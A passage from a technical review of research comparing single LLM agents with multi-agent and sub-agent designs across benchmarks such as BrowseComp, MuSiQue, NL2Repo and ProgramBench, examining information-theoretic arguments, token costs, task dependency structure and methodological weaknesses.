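BrowseComp has over 1,200 questions, so the gain is about two standard errors for Opus 4.6 and more than four for Mythos 5. The scoring for Opus 4.6 slightly favored the team. Anthropic found that some runs had reached answers through unintended leaks. It marked three such single-agent answers wrong but let the team retry 11 questions with the leaks removed, and the team still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have reduced the gain from 2.8 points to about 2.2.

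These single agents were stronger baselines than SearchSwarm's, which had one context and no compaction. According to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, the single agent with Opus 4.8 could use compaction. But the scores alone still don't show how much compute each run used. A single agent can also use a lot of compute. Steel.dev lists one with the newer Opus 5 at 90.8%, with a budget of ten million tokens and compaction every 200,000 tokens.

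### An argument from information theory

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from sub-agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a multi-agent system computes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much uncertainty about Y disappears, on average, when one reads C. Since M comes only from C, a theorem called the data processing inequality says that

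I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, or three bits of uncertainty. If C identifies the correct one, it provides all three bits. A report that narrows the choice to two provides two bits, so its reader has to guess and will be wrong half the time. A better report could provide the third bit, but no report can provide more than C does.

More information doesn't always mean fewer errors, so Tran and Kiela prove the claim about errors separately. Take the best possible rule for answering from M. Someone who has C can first produce M from it, by the same process and with the same random choices, and then apply that rule. This gives the same answers with the same probabilities, and therefore the same error rate. The best rule for answering from C must be at least as good, because it could always fall back on this simulation. If P_e is the lowest achievable error rate,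 then

P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M).

### Where the argument stops applying

The proof is correct, but it assumes a reader that uses the context perfectly and has unlimited compute. This reader simulates the sub-agents by repeating all their work, and the proof doesn't count the compute this takes. The inequality has no term for a token budget, although Tran and Kiela present it as an argument about fixed budgets.

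Suppose C contains a 300-digit number and Y is its smallest prime factor. C determines Y, so no message can contain more information about Y than C does. But for a model with only 1,000 tokens of thinking, a message that states the factor is far more useful than the number. A sub-agent's report can help in the same way, by giving the orchestrator the result of work it doesn't have enough compute to do. The theorem doesn't address whether the sub-agent could do that work with less compute than a single agent.

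Real models also overlook things in their context. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context C̃, the part of C that the model can effectively use. The theorem still ranks C above M, but not C̃ above M. If context rot makes a single agent miss a clue on page 40, a sub-agent that reads only that page may report it.

For agents with tools, the main limitation is that M has to come from C. In Anthropic's example, the sub-agents looked up board members whom the single agent never found. If E is this additional evidence, the theorem only says that

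I(Y;C,E) ≥ I(Y;M).

An ideal single agent that had read all the same pages would do at least as well as one that read the reports. The theorem doesn't cover a single agent that has read only C.

At equal compute, the result depends on which setup gathers more useful evidence per token. Separate contexts have an advantage here because an agent rereads its growing context at every call. Suppose an agent reads 20 pages of 5,000 tokens each, one per call. Its total input is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million tokens. Four sub-agents that read five pages each need only 300,000 in total. Instructions, briefs and duplicated searches reduce this saving, as do provider discounts for repeated input. The saving disappears if understanding one page requires having read the others.

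### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, FRAMES and the four-step questions of MuSiQue. The models had no tools. Four models took part: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent received the whole budget of thinking tokens, which excludes prompts and final answers, in one call. Five multi-agent designs divided the same budget among their agents:

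- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into steps, and a chain of agents carries them out, each reading the earlier outputs.
- **Parallel subtasks:** a planner splits the question into independent parts for agents to solve simultaneously.
- **Parallel roles:** two agents try to solve the whole question, while another collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticize and improve on each other's answers.
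- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

All five designs ended with a call that combined the agents' outputs or chose between them. Average accuracy over the four models and two question sets was as follows:

| Budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
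| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. Most of the multi-agent designs did better there, but the budgets weren't equal in practice, because Gemini's thinking budget is a guide rather than a strict limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the single agent used 84 thinking tokens by Google's count, while the sequential design used about 300. For the two open models, whose limits held, debate's lead shrinks from 8 points to about 2. Even that lead may come from the outputs that every agent in a team writes, which the budget doesn't count.

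With larger budgets, the single agent's advantage over the sequential design looks real. Some of the published confidence intervals are unreliable, and a few don't contain the score they belong to. But Tran and Kiela also counted the questions that only one of the two designs got right, and chance would rarely produce splits as uneven as theirs. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Qwen3 got 96 right only as a single agent and 60 only with the sequential design. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 124 and 72.

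Neither design makes the other redundant, because each answered questions that the other got wrong. On the 72 questions that only the sequential design got right, it considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did. However, on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the sequential agents' reasoning but not in their final answer. The single agent had the same problem on nine of the 72 questions.

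Debate was a partial exception to the pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it beat the ordinary single agent on MuSiQue at every budget, and by 3 to 5 points at budgets of 500 tokens or more. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering narrowed this gap, and closed it at 2,000 tokens. This suggests part of debate's advantage came from getting the model to think longer.

The experiment gave single agents and teams the same token limit, but they used different amounts. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3 as a single agent used 1,307 on average for a FRAMES question and answered 26.3% correctly. The parallel roles used 4,850 and reached 27.1%. So the teams nearly caught up at high limits, but they used several times as many tokens. But a single agent that stops reasoning after 1,300 tokens can't benefit from a higher limit, and dividing the work is one way to make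 a model use the extra tokens.

With no limit on thinking, the single agent and the sequential design scored within 0.3 points of each other on MuSiQue for four of five Gemini models, including the weakest and the strongest. The strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.1% of the questions correctly as a single agent and 48.9% in the sequential design. The fifth model, Gemini 2 Flash, scored 3.9 points higher as a single agent.

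### Damaging the single agent's reasoning

Do sub-agents catch up when the context becomes harder to use? Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue, at a budget of 1,000 tokens. They didn't damage the question or any documents. The model first wrote its reasoning, a program altered that text, and the model then had to answer from the altered version. These are some of the results:

| Change to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential |
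|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced with random ones | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The sequential design overtook the single agent when the program replaced or masked most of the reasoning. Its largest lead was 2.5 points, or about 29 questions. The sequential design lost almost no accuracy in that condition, possibly because the program altered each agent's private reasoning but not the outputs that the agents passed to each other, so a written intermediate result could survive damage to the reasoning behind it.

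This supports the prediction that sub-agents become competitive when a single agent can't use its context. But random words don't closely resemble the searches and failed attempts that fill a long context. Irrelevant sentences are a closer match, and the single agent stayed ahead when the program added them.

### Multi-agent systems against five samples and a vote

A single agent can also spend more compute by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, used this method, called self-consistency, as their main baseline. They compared five answers and a vote with six systems that design or select multi-agent arrangements automatically, including MAS-Orchestra. For GPT-5, the table shows accuracy and total cost, with the most accurate of the six systems in the last column:

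| Test | One answer | Five answers and a vote | Best automatic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |

On three of the four tests, the best automatic system did no better than voting. On GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp-Plus, voting hardly improved on a single answer, which cost less than a fifth as much. On the mathematics questions, the MAS-Zero system scored 4.3 points higher than voting but cost 11 times as much. MAS-Orchestra was better value on those questions, scoring 37.6% for $147.

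Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that voting consistently beats automatic multi-agent systems, but their results contain exceptions. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat voting by 4.2 points at a lower cost with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each gap amounts to seven questions out of 166, so it may be due to chance.

The comparison also favours voting in two ways. The researchers report the best scores they observed for the baselines, but averages over three runs for most of the multi-agent systems. They also count the cost of searching for a good arrangement, which some systems do only once, before answering any questions. That cost would be negligible if the arrangement were then used for a million questions. But MAS-Zero designs a new arrangement for every question, so its cost would stay high.

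The researchers then examined what the agents did and found that in DyLAN, agents with different expert roles agreed immediately on over 90% of questions with GPT-5. With GPT-4o, giving all the agents the same general role worked about as well as giving them different ones. AFlow, which searches for the best workflow, often produced a form of voting. Half of its 14 final workflows sent the same prompt to the model three times and combined the answers, which used extra compute without dividing the work.

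### A team designed for the task

To test whether the tasks explained this result, Jwalapuram and colleagues created 588 problems that are easy to divide. Each contains tables of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. The system has to find the dates on which each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, then name the investor with the earliest or latest date. Each investor's dates can be calculated separately.

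The researchers also built a multi-agent system by hand. One agent extracts the names, targets and criteria from the problem. For each investor, a second agent looks up the prices and trades, and a third does the calculations. An ordinary Python program starts these agents, processes the investors in parallel and determines the winner.

| Model | Five answers and a vote | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
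| GPT-4o | 22.1%, $170 | 22.6%, $245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1%, $15 | 36.1%, $5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0%, $478 | 96.5%, $555 |

With GPT-5, the hand-built team gained almost 40 points for 16% more money, which is far too large a gain to be chance. MAS-Orchestra gained six points at nearly twice the cost of voting. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the hand-built team because it still made mistakes when looking up prices and doing the arithmetic.

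This is the clearest case here of a team beating a single model at similar cost, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separate agents. The human designers worked out the team's steps in advance and the Python program made the final comparison without error, while the single model had to find its own method and do everything in text. A fairer test would give one agent the same list of steps and let it run the same code. It is also unclear how much the team gained from shorter contexts, because the researchers estimate the average problem at about 4,300 tokens in one place but put the price data alone at over 50,000 in another.

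Neither study tested agents that work for hours with a command line or live web search. Equal-cost experiments on long coding tasks come closer.

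## Which kinds of task suit delegation?

A hand-built team with GPT-5 gained almost 40 points on problems that divide neatly by investor, while automatically designed teams seldom beat voting on ordinary benchmarks. One likely reason is that delegation works best when each part of a task needs little from the others. Many research questions and batches of separate requests have this structure, but a step in a software task often relies on many earlier ones.

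### Bridge edges

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, make this idea precise by treating a trajectory as a graph. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from step i to a later step t if the agent needs step i to act well at step t. Formally, let Q be the expected result of the action at step t. There is an arrow if

Q(with step i deleted from the history) < Q(with the full history) − δ,

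where δ is a small threshold. A bridge edge is an arrow that forms the only connection between two parts of the graph, so removing it leaves two separate pieces.

Suppose an agent rebuilding delta reads the documentation for the command-line options (step 1), writes the code for them (step 2) and tests it (step 3). Each of these steps uses the ones before it. The agent then writes the syntax highlighting on top of the tested code (step 4), runs it on a sample file (step 5) and corrects the colours (step 6). If steps 4 to 6 need only the result of step 3, the arrow from step 3 to step 4 is a bridge edge, and a sub-agent could take over at step 4 with a short brief. If step 6 also needs a detail from the documentation in step 1, two arrows connect the first three steps to the last three, so neither is a bridge edge.

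The definition can miss a dependency when the same fact appears twice, because deleting either copy alone does no harm, even if deleting both would. Yuan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that a trajectory has no redundant steps, but real trajectories often have them.

### How much rereading a split saves

The data-processing argument compares what agents could learn from their contexts. Yuan and colleagues instead count how much text the agents have to reread. If step i takes up c(i) tokens, the context cost of a single agent with T steps is

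C = Σₜ Σ_{i<t} c(i), for t from 1 to T,

because the model reads all earlier steps again at every new step. A sub-agent's cost has the same form for its own steps, plus a charge for anything it receives across a bridge edge. An item of c tokens that it keeps in its context for n steps adds c · n.

Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting a trajectory at a bridge edge never raises the total, because the second agent carries only one item from the first part, and only from the step that needs it. A single agent would carry every item from the first part through all the steps of the second.

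Take a task of 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent rereads 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) tokens, or 4.95 million. Other designs compare as follows:

| Design | Tokens reread |
|---|---|
| One agent with 100 steps | 4.95 million |
| Four agents with 25 steps each | 1.2 million |
| The same, but three agents each carry one earlier item throughout | 1.275 million |
| Four agents that each first repeat 20 steps of shared background | 3.96 million |

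Splitting the task cleanly among four agents saves about three quarters of the rereading, and passing on three items adds only 75,000 tokens. But repeating 20 steps of background in each agent's context reduces the saving to a fifth. With 26 repeated steps, the four agents reread more than the single agent would.

Provider discounts for repeated input (cached tokens) reduce the saving in money. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the single agent's input costs as much as 584,000 ordinary tokens, and the input for the four agents with repeated background costs as much as 554,000. The four agents save only 5% on input, and they take 180 steps instead of 100, so their extra output could easily cancel the saving. The formula also leaves out compaction, which would shorten the single agent's context.

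Splitting a task at a bridge edge may leave sub-agents working one after another. In a chain where each step needs only the one before it, every arrow is a bridge edge. Splitting the chain saves rereading, but each sub-agent still has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### Rereading and mistakes

Delegation can reduce token use without reducing mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models delegation as a trade-off between the accuracy a single agent loses as its context grows and the accuracy a team loses at each handover. If the context is short enough for the single agent to stay equally accurate throughout, splitting the task is worse whenever handovers lose any accuracy.

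Suppose a single agent gets 99% of steps right on average over a long task, while agents with fresh contexts get 99.5% right. Over 100 steps, the single agent has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. Four agents with fresh contexts, splitting those steps between them, have a 61% chance if all three handovers succeed. They lose this advantage if each handover succeeds less than about 85% of the time.

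*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* attributes GPT-5's gain on the investor problems to fresh contexts, which spare each agent from reading the full price table. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because it is unclear how long the problems were and the team of agents also had a procedure written by humans.

### Predicting where to split

An orchestrator has to decide what to delegate before the trajectory exists, so it can't look up the bridge edges in advance. Yuan and colleagues built a method called SAIGE that predicts them during the task:

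1. After a step, the agent estimates which later steps will need its result.
2. If only one will, the program checks whether that link would be a bridge edge in the graph so far.
3. If so, it starts a sub-agent for the work beyond the link, and the parent agent waits.
4. The sub-agent saves its result when it finishes, and other agents retrieve the result only when they need it.
5. If the sub-agent fails, the parent records the failure and tries again, up to a limit.

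A wrong prediction can stall the work as well as waste tokens. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agents had to build the game *Doom* for a simulated MIPS processor. The right build settings depend on the simulator's memory layout, but the predicted graph lacked this link. One agent therefore configured the build without knowing the layout, and kept changing settings that had nothing to do with the problem. Another kept rebuilding and testing the program while it waited for a version that worked, and neither could make progress.

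### Coding compared with research and everyday tasks

Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three generic delegation methods. TDAG creates a sub-agent for each subtask and adjusts the remaining subtasks as results come in. DynTaskMAS runs a graph of subtasks in parallel. In Graph-of-Agents (GoA), agents with different roles refine each other's answers. All the methods ran in the Codex harness with at most four agents. The comparison did not include the native sub-agents that coding products now offer.

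Besides Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo, the agents attempted Deep Research Bench II, which grades research reports against criteria drawn from expert reports, and AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday tasks graded with checklists. All scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | TDAG | DynTaskMAS | GoA | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 |
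| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 45.4 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II, GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 50.9 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 59.9 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 71.8 |
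| AgentIF-OneDay, GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 74.4 |

On the two coding benchmarks, the generic methods scored below the single agent in all 12 comparisons. On research and everyday tasks, they scored above it in nine of 12, and all three exceptions involved GoA. Some of the individual gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is the same for both models. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent on coding and had the highest score on the other two benchmarks.

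However, SAIGE did not achieve the large savings the formula predicts. On research and everyday tasks, its agents together read only 2% to 5% less input than the single agent. On the research benchmark, they wrote nearly three times as much output. Reading less in total therefore cannot explain most of SAIGE's gains there. Each agent may have worked better with a shorter context, or the extra output may have made the reports more complete.

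The evidence that bridge edges explain the difference between the benchmarks is limited. Yuan and colleagues say that coding trajectories contain fewer bridge edges, but they show the full dependencies for only one trajectory from Terminal-Bench and one from AgentIF-OneDay. They inferred these dependencies from the meaning of the steps. A more direct test would be to count the bridge edges in each task and check whether tasks with more of them gain more from delegation.

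The best number of agents fits the account somewhat better. AgentIF-OneDay tasks had 2.82 bridge edges on average, which would divide a task into about four parts. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE scored 62.5 with a limit of two agents, 71.8 with four and 64.0 with six. With a limit of six, the agents read nearly twice as much input as with four. Letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents also lowered the score. But the researchers had chosen four as their default after pilot experiments, so the peak at four does not independently confirm the account.

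Some coding tasks also have parts that agents can work on separately. In *Agensh* (2026), agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to reproduce five large programs. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight and 28.8% with 128. This suggests that a large enough program offers some work for many agents. It does not show that dividing the work is efficient, because 128 agents can use far more compute in six hours than one.

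### Financial analysis and Minecraft recipes

A broader experiment, first published in December 2025, tested five designs on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its latest version covers 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. The designs were:

- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
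- **Centralized:** an orchestrator directs three sub-agents over several rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate with each other.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange messages.

These are average success rates over the models, rounded to whole percentages:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
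| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft recipes) | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Relative to the single agent, the orchestrator raised success on financial analysis by 81% but halved it on PlanCraft. In one financial task about a merger, three sub-agents could research regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent searched one source after another and didn't cover them all.

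In PlanCraft, an agent has to craft an item from the materials it holds. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A team of three assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did work that required a separate agent. The task had so few steps that delegation could save almost no rereading, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

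The researchers also rated each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1. Finance Agent scored 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, although delegation had opposite effects on them. So a general measure of complexity doesn't identify the tasks that suit delegation. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much teams lost on the benchmark.

The designs differed in how far they let errors spread. On the researchers' measure of error amplification, where a single agent scores 1, the centralized design scored 4.4, the hybrid 5.1, the decentralized 7.8 and the independent 17.2. The centralized design's low score makes sense because its orchestrator can check each report before using it, while the independent design has no checks.

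The factor of 17.2 for independent agents estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents.

The experiment's most robust statistical result was that delegation helped less when the single agent was already good, with a turning point at a success rate of about 45%. That threshold is a poor rule for deciding when to delegate, because Claude Mythos 5 on BrowseComp and GPT-5.6 Luna on everyday tasks were both well above it as single agents and still scored higher with sub-agents. A strong single agent has less room to improve, but sub-agents can still help if the task divides well.

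The experiment also has limitations. The researchers used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, so the success rate for a single model and design has a margin of error of about 20 points. Single agents could take at most ten turns, so the tasks were short. The researchers aimed to give all designs the same number of tokens, but centralized teams had about the same success rate as single agents and less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This suggests that the teams used about three times as many tokens, which would, if anything, have favoured them.

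Their formula for choosing a design picked the best one in 87% of held-out combinations. It did worse on newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted the hybrid design would perform best with GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, but that design wasn't the best with any of them.

### Batches of independent tasks

Delegation should help most when the parts of a task don't depend on each other. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, using batches of 5 to 80 medical tasks. Each task was to find a research abstract, extract a detail from a hospital discharge note or calculate a dose. They compared a single agent that received the whole batch with an orchestrator that gave each task to a separate sub-agent with one tool.

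| | Single agent, 5 tasks | Single agent, 80 tasks | Sub-agents, 5 tasks | Sub-agents, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of four models | 73.1% | 16.6% | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% | 96% | 91.4% |
| Tokens, GPT-4.1-mini | 25,000 | 3.9 million | 3,700 | 60,000 |

The token counts fit the context-cost formula well. When the number of tasks rose 16-fold, the sub-agents' token use also rose about 16-fold, but the single agent's rose 156-fold because it kept rereading the growing record. With GPT-4.1-mini, delegation took three times as long as the single agent for a batch of five tasks, but about a third as long for a batch of 80.

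Accuracy would probably fall less with current agents. The models tested were old or small, including Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, and many large single-agent batches with these two ended without an answer in the required format. The result also doesn't show that such batches need an orchestrator. An ordinary program could start a new agent for each task, since no task depends on the results of the others.

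### Five dimensions of a task

Most tasks lie between a batch of unrelated requests and a tightly connected program. To vary their structure systematically, Ke and colleagues created MASBench, a set of puzzles with known dependencies. Most are arithmetic problems in which one quantity depends on others. The puzzles vary along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
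| Depth | The longest chain of subtasks that leads to the answer | A calculation where each result feeds into the next |
| Horizon | How many intermediate answers the agent must carry forward | Four problems, with later ones reusing earlier answers |
| Breadth | The largest number of results that one subtask needs | A total that combines several separate quantities |
| Parallel | How many independent parts the task has | Four problems that share no answers |
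| Robustness | How many subtasks contain a misleading note | A problem with a false intermediate result added |

When the sub-agents ran on a weak model, Qwen-2.5-7B, teams beat the single agent on every dimension except depth. This fits the idea that a strict sequence of steps leaves little to divide among agents. With a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, teams had little advantage on depth, horizon, breadth and parallel. Ke and colleagues conclude that teams help most when a task is at the edge of what the sub-agents can do. But the puzzles are short and require no tools, so they hardly test whether sub-agents help by keeping long logs out of the main context.

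On robustness, the teams did far better than the single agent even with the stronger model, but this gain depended on the orchestrator learning to distrust misleading notes in the puzzles. It had trained on puzzles with such notes, and in one case it added a final agent that warned the others about misleading information. The single agent had no extra training and scored close to zero. When Ke and colleagues left the puzzles with misleading notes out of the training, the teams also scored close to zero, so having several agents was not enough.

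### Recognizing a suitable task

Even when a task divides well, the model still has to identify it as one to delegate. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels 89 of 166 workplace tasks as needing sub-agents and the other 77 as manageable by the main agent alone. The labels are based on whether parts of the task could run in parallel and whether a sub-agent could keep bulky search results out of the main context. For each task that needs sub-agents, the benchmark also specifies which ones to start and when.

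They then tested eight models in a harness based on Kimi Code. Delegation generally raised costs. It improved success and speed for most of the open models, but made the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, less successful and slower. Some of the gains came from parallel work and from keeping material out of the main context, while unnecessary or duplicated delegation only added cost.

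The instructions also affected how often the main agent delegated. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it delegated too rarely when it had only general-purpose sub-agents, and too often when it had to consult a planning sub-agent first. Specialized sub-agents, such as one for financial markets and one for office reports, worked best.

Ding and colleagues score models on an index that combines how well they delegate with how much they benefit from it. A model that delegated exactly as specified but gained nothing over a single agent would score 50%. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 24.6%, so models could decide much better when and what to delegate. Only Kimi K3 improved success, speed and cost at once, and it may have had an advantage because the harness came from its developer.

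## Do sub-agents help on long coding tasks?

Yuan and colleagues found that generic delegation methods lowered scores on coding tasks, but they did not test the sub-agents built into coding products. Lyu and colleagues tested Codex's sub-agents on tasks that typically take a single agent half an hour or more. Using sub-agents made the finished programs slightly better but cost about three times as much.

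### Sixty random tasks

The researchers drew 30 tasks each from NL2Repo and ProgramBench, with ten at each of three difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task both alone and with permission to delegate. One sentence in the prompt gave this permission, and the main agent decided how many sub-agents to start and what work to give them. It delegated in every run where it was allowed to, typically to seven to ten sub-agents. A run ended when the agent declared the task finished, or after four hours. In a third setup, the sub-agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol.

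| | Single agent | With Luna sub-agents | With Sol sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, hidden tests passed | 67.7% | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| NL2Repo, average cost | $3.02 | $5.12 | $11.56 |
| NL2Repo, average time | 27 min | 34 min | 19 min |
| ProgramBench, hidden tests passed | 76.2% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| ProgramBench, average cost | $5.69 | $6.08 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, average time | 39 min | 28 min | 40 min |

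With Luna, runs with sub-agents scored slightly lower than single-agent runs. They still cost more because the main agent did more work. On NL2Repo, the main agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as an entire single-agent run.

Newer models also gained a little from sub-agents running the same model. On ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 69.5% to 71.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 79.5% to 84.2%. Across all four comparisons, the gain was between 1.2 and 4.7 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

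Gains this small are hard to tell from chance. A task's score usually differs by about 7 points between reruns, which gives the average gain over 30 tasks a standard error of at least 1.6 points. On a task called quinn, sub-agents added 1.0 point in one comparison and 28.4 in the next. But when Lyu and colleagues averaged two runs of each setup with GPT-5.6 Sol, sub-agents scored 2.2 points higher overall and did better on 22 of the 30 tasks. If sub-agents made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so there probably is a small gain. On NL2Repo, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3.3 to +8.4 points.

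More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain from sub-agents came from one task, hush, where it passed 13.0% of the tests alone and 87.7% with sub-agents. The 13.0% was probably a bad run, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed 91.1% alone. The median gain across tasks was 1.5 points.

Sol sub-agents gave GPT-5.6 Sol an early lead only on NL2Repo. After five minutes, the runs with sub-agents had passed 47.2% of the tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules written in parallel start passing early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until the main agent has connected the parts.

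### What the same money buys

Lyu and colleagues saved and scored the code every five minutes, so they could compare the setups after each had spent the same amount of money. At $3 per task, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had passed 67.1% of the NL2Repo tests, compared with 31.5% for the agent with Sol sub-agents. On ProgramBench, the single agent led at every budget up to about $23.

This comparison is unfair to both sides. The main agent wasn't told that its work would be scored at $3, and a run that ends up costing $18 can be expected to have little finished by then. But the single agent stopped after spending $5.69 on average, so comparisons at higher budgets are between its finished program and one that cost far more. They don't show what a single agent could have done with the rest of the money.

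### A short instruction instead of sub-agents

Lyu and colleagues looked at what the sub-agents did. In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 sub-agents, and only two of them wrote code for the program itself. The others ran the original program on different inputs and reported how it behaved, which a single agent could also do.

The researchers therefore gave a single agent a short extra instruction. Before writing any code, the agent was to try every command, option and input format of the original program and record the exact results. It was then to check each recorded behaviour before finishing. They tested this on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks because sub-agents had helped more on hard tasks than on easy and medium ones.

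| Model | Single agent | Gain with instruction | Gain with sub-agents | Extra cost, instruction | Extra cost, sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +6.7 | +8.8 | +50% | +275% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +0.8 | +6.0 | +5% | +291% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | −1.5 | +2.8 | −9% | +176% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction achieved about three quarters of the sub-agents' gain for less than a fifth of their extra cost. The database tool atlas is the clearest example. These are average scores and costs per run, with all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices:

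| Model on atlas | Single agent | With instruction | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.4%, $2.20 | 75.0%, $3.80 | 76.8%, $31.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70.2%, $3.50 | 72.8%, $1.60 | 79.1%, $9.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.2%, $4.70 | 88.4%, $5.00 | 90.5%, $11.70 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 45% and 50% in three runs on its own and about 75% in both runs with the instruction, so this difference is not due to chance. Sub-agents raised the score by less than two more points and cost eight times as much as the instruction.

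An agent can test its work and still miss a large problem, as happened with the typing tutor gittype. Command-line programs have separate channels for normal output and errors. GPT-5.6 Sol merged the two when it compared its program with the original, so it never noticed that its error messages went to the wrong channel. In each single-agent run, this mistake alone caused 56 to 75 failures on tests that both runs with sub-agents passed.

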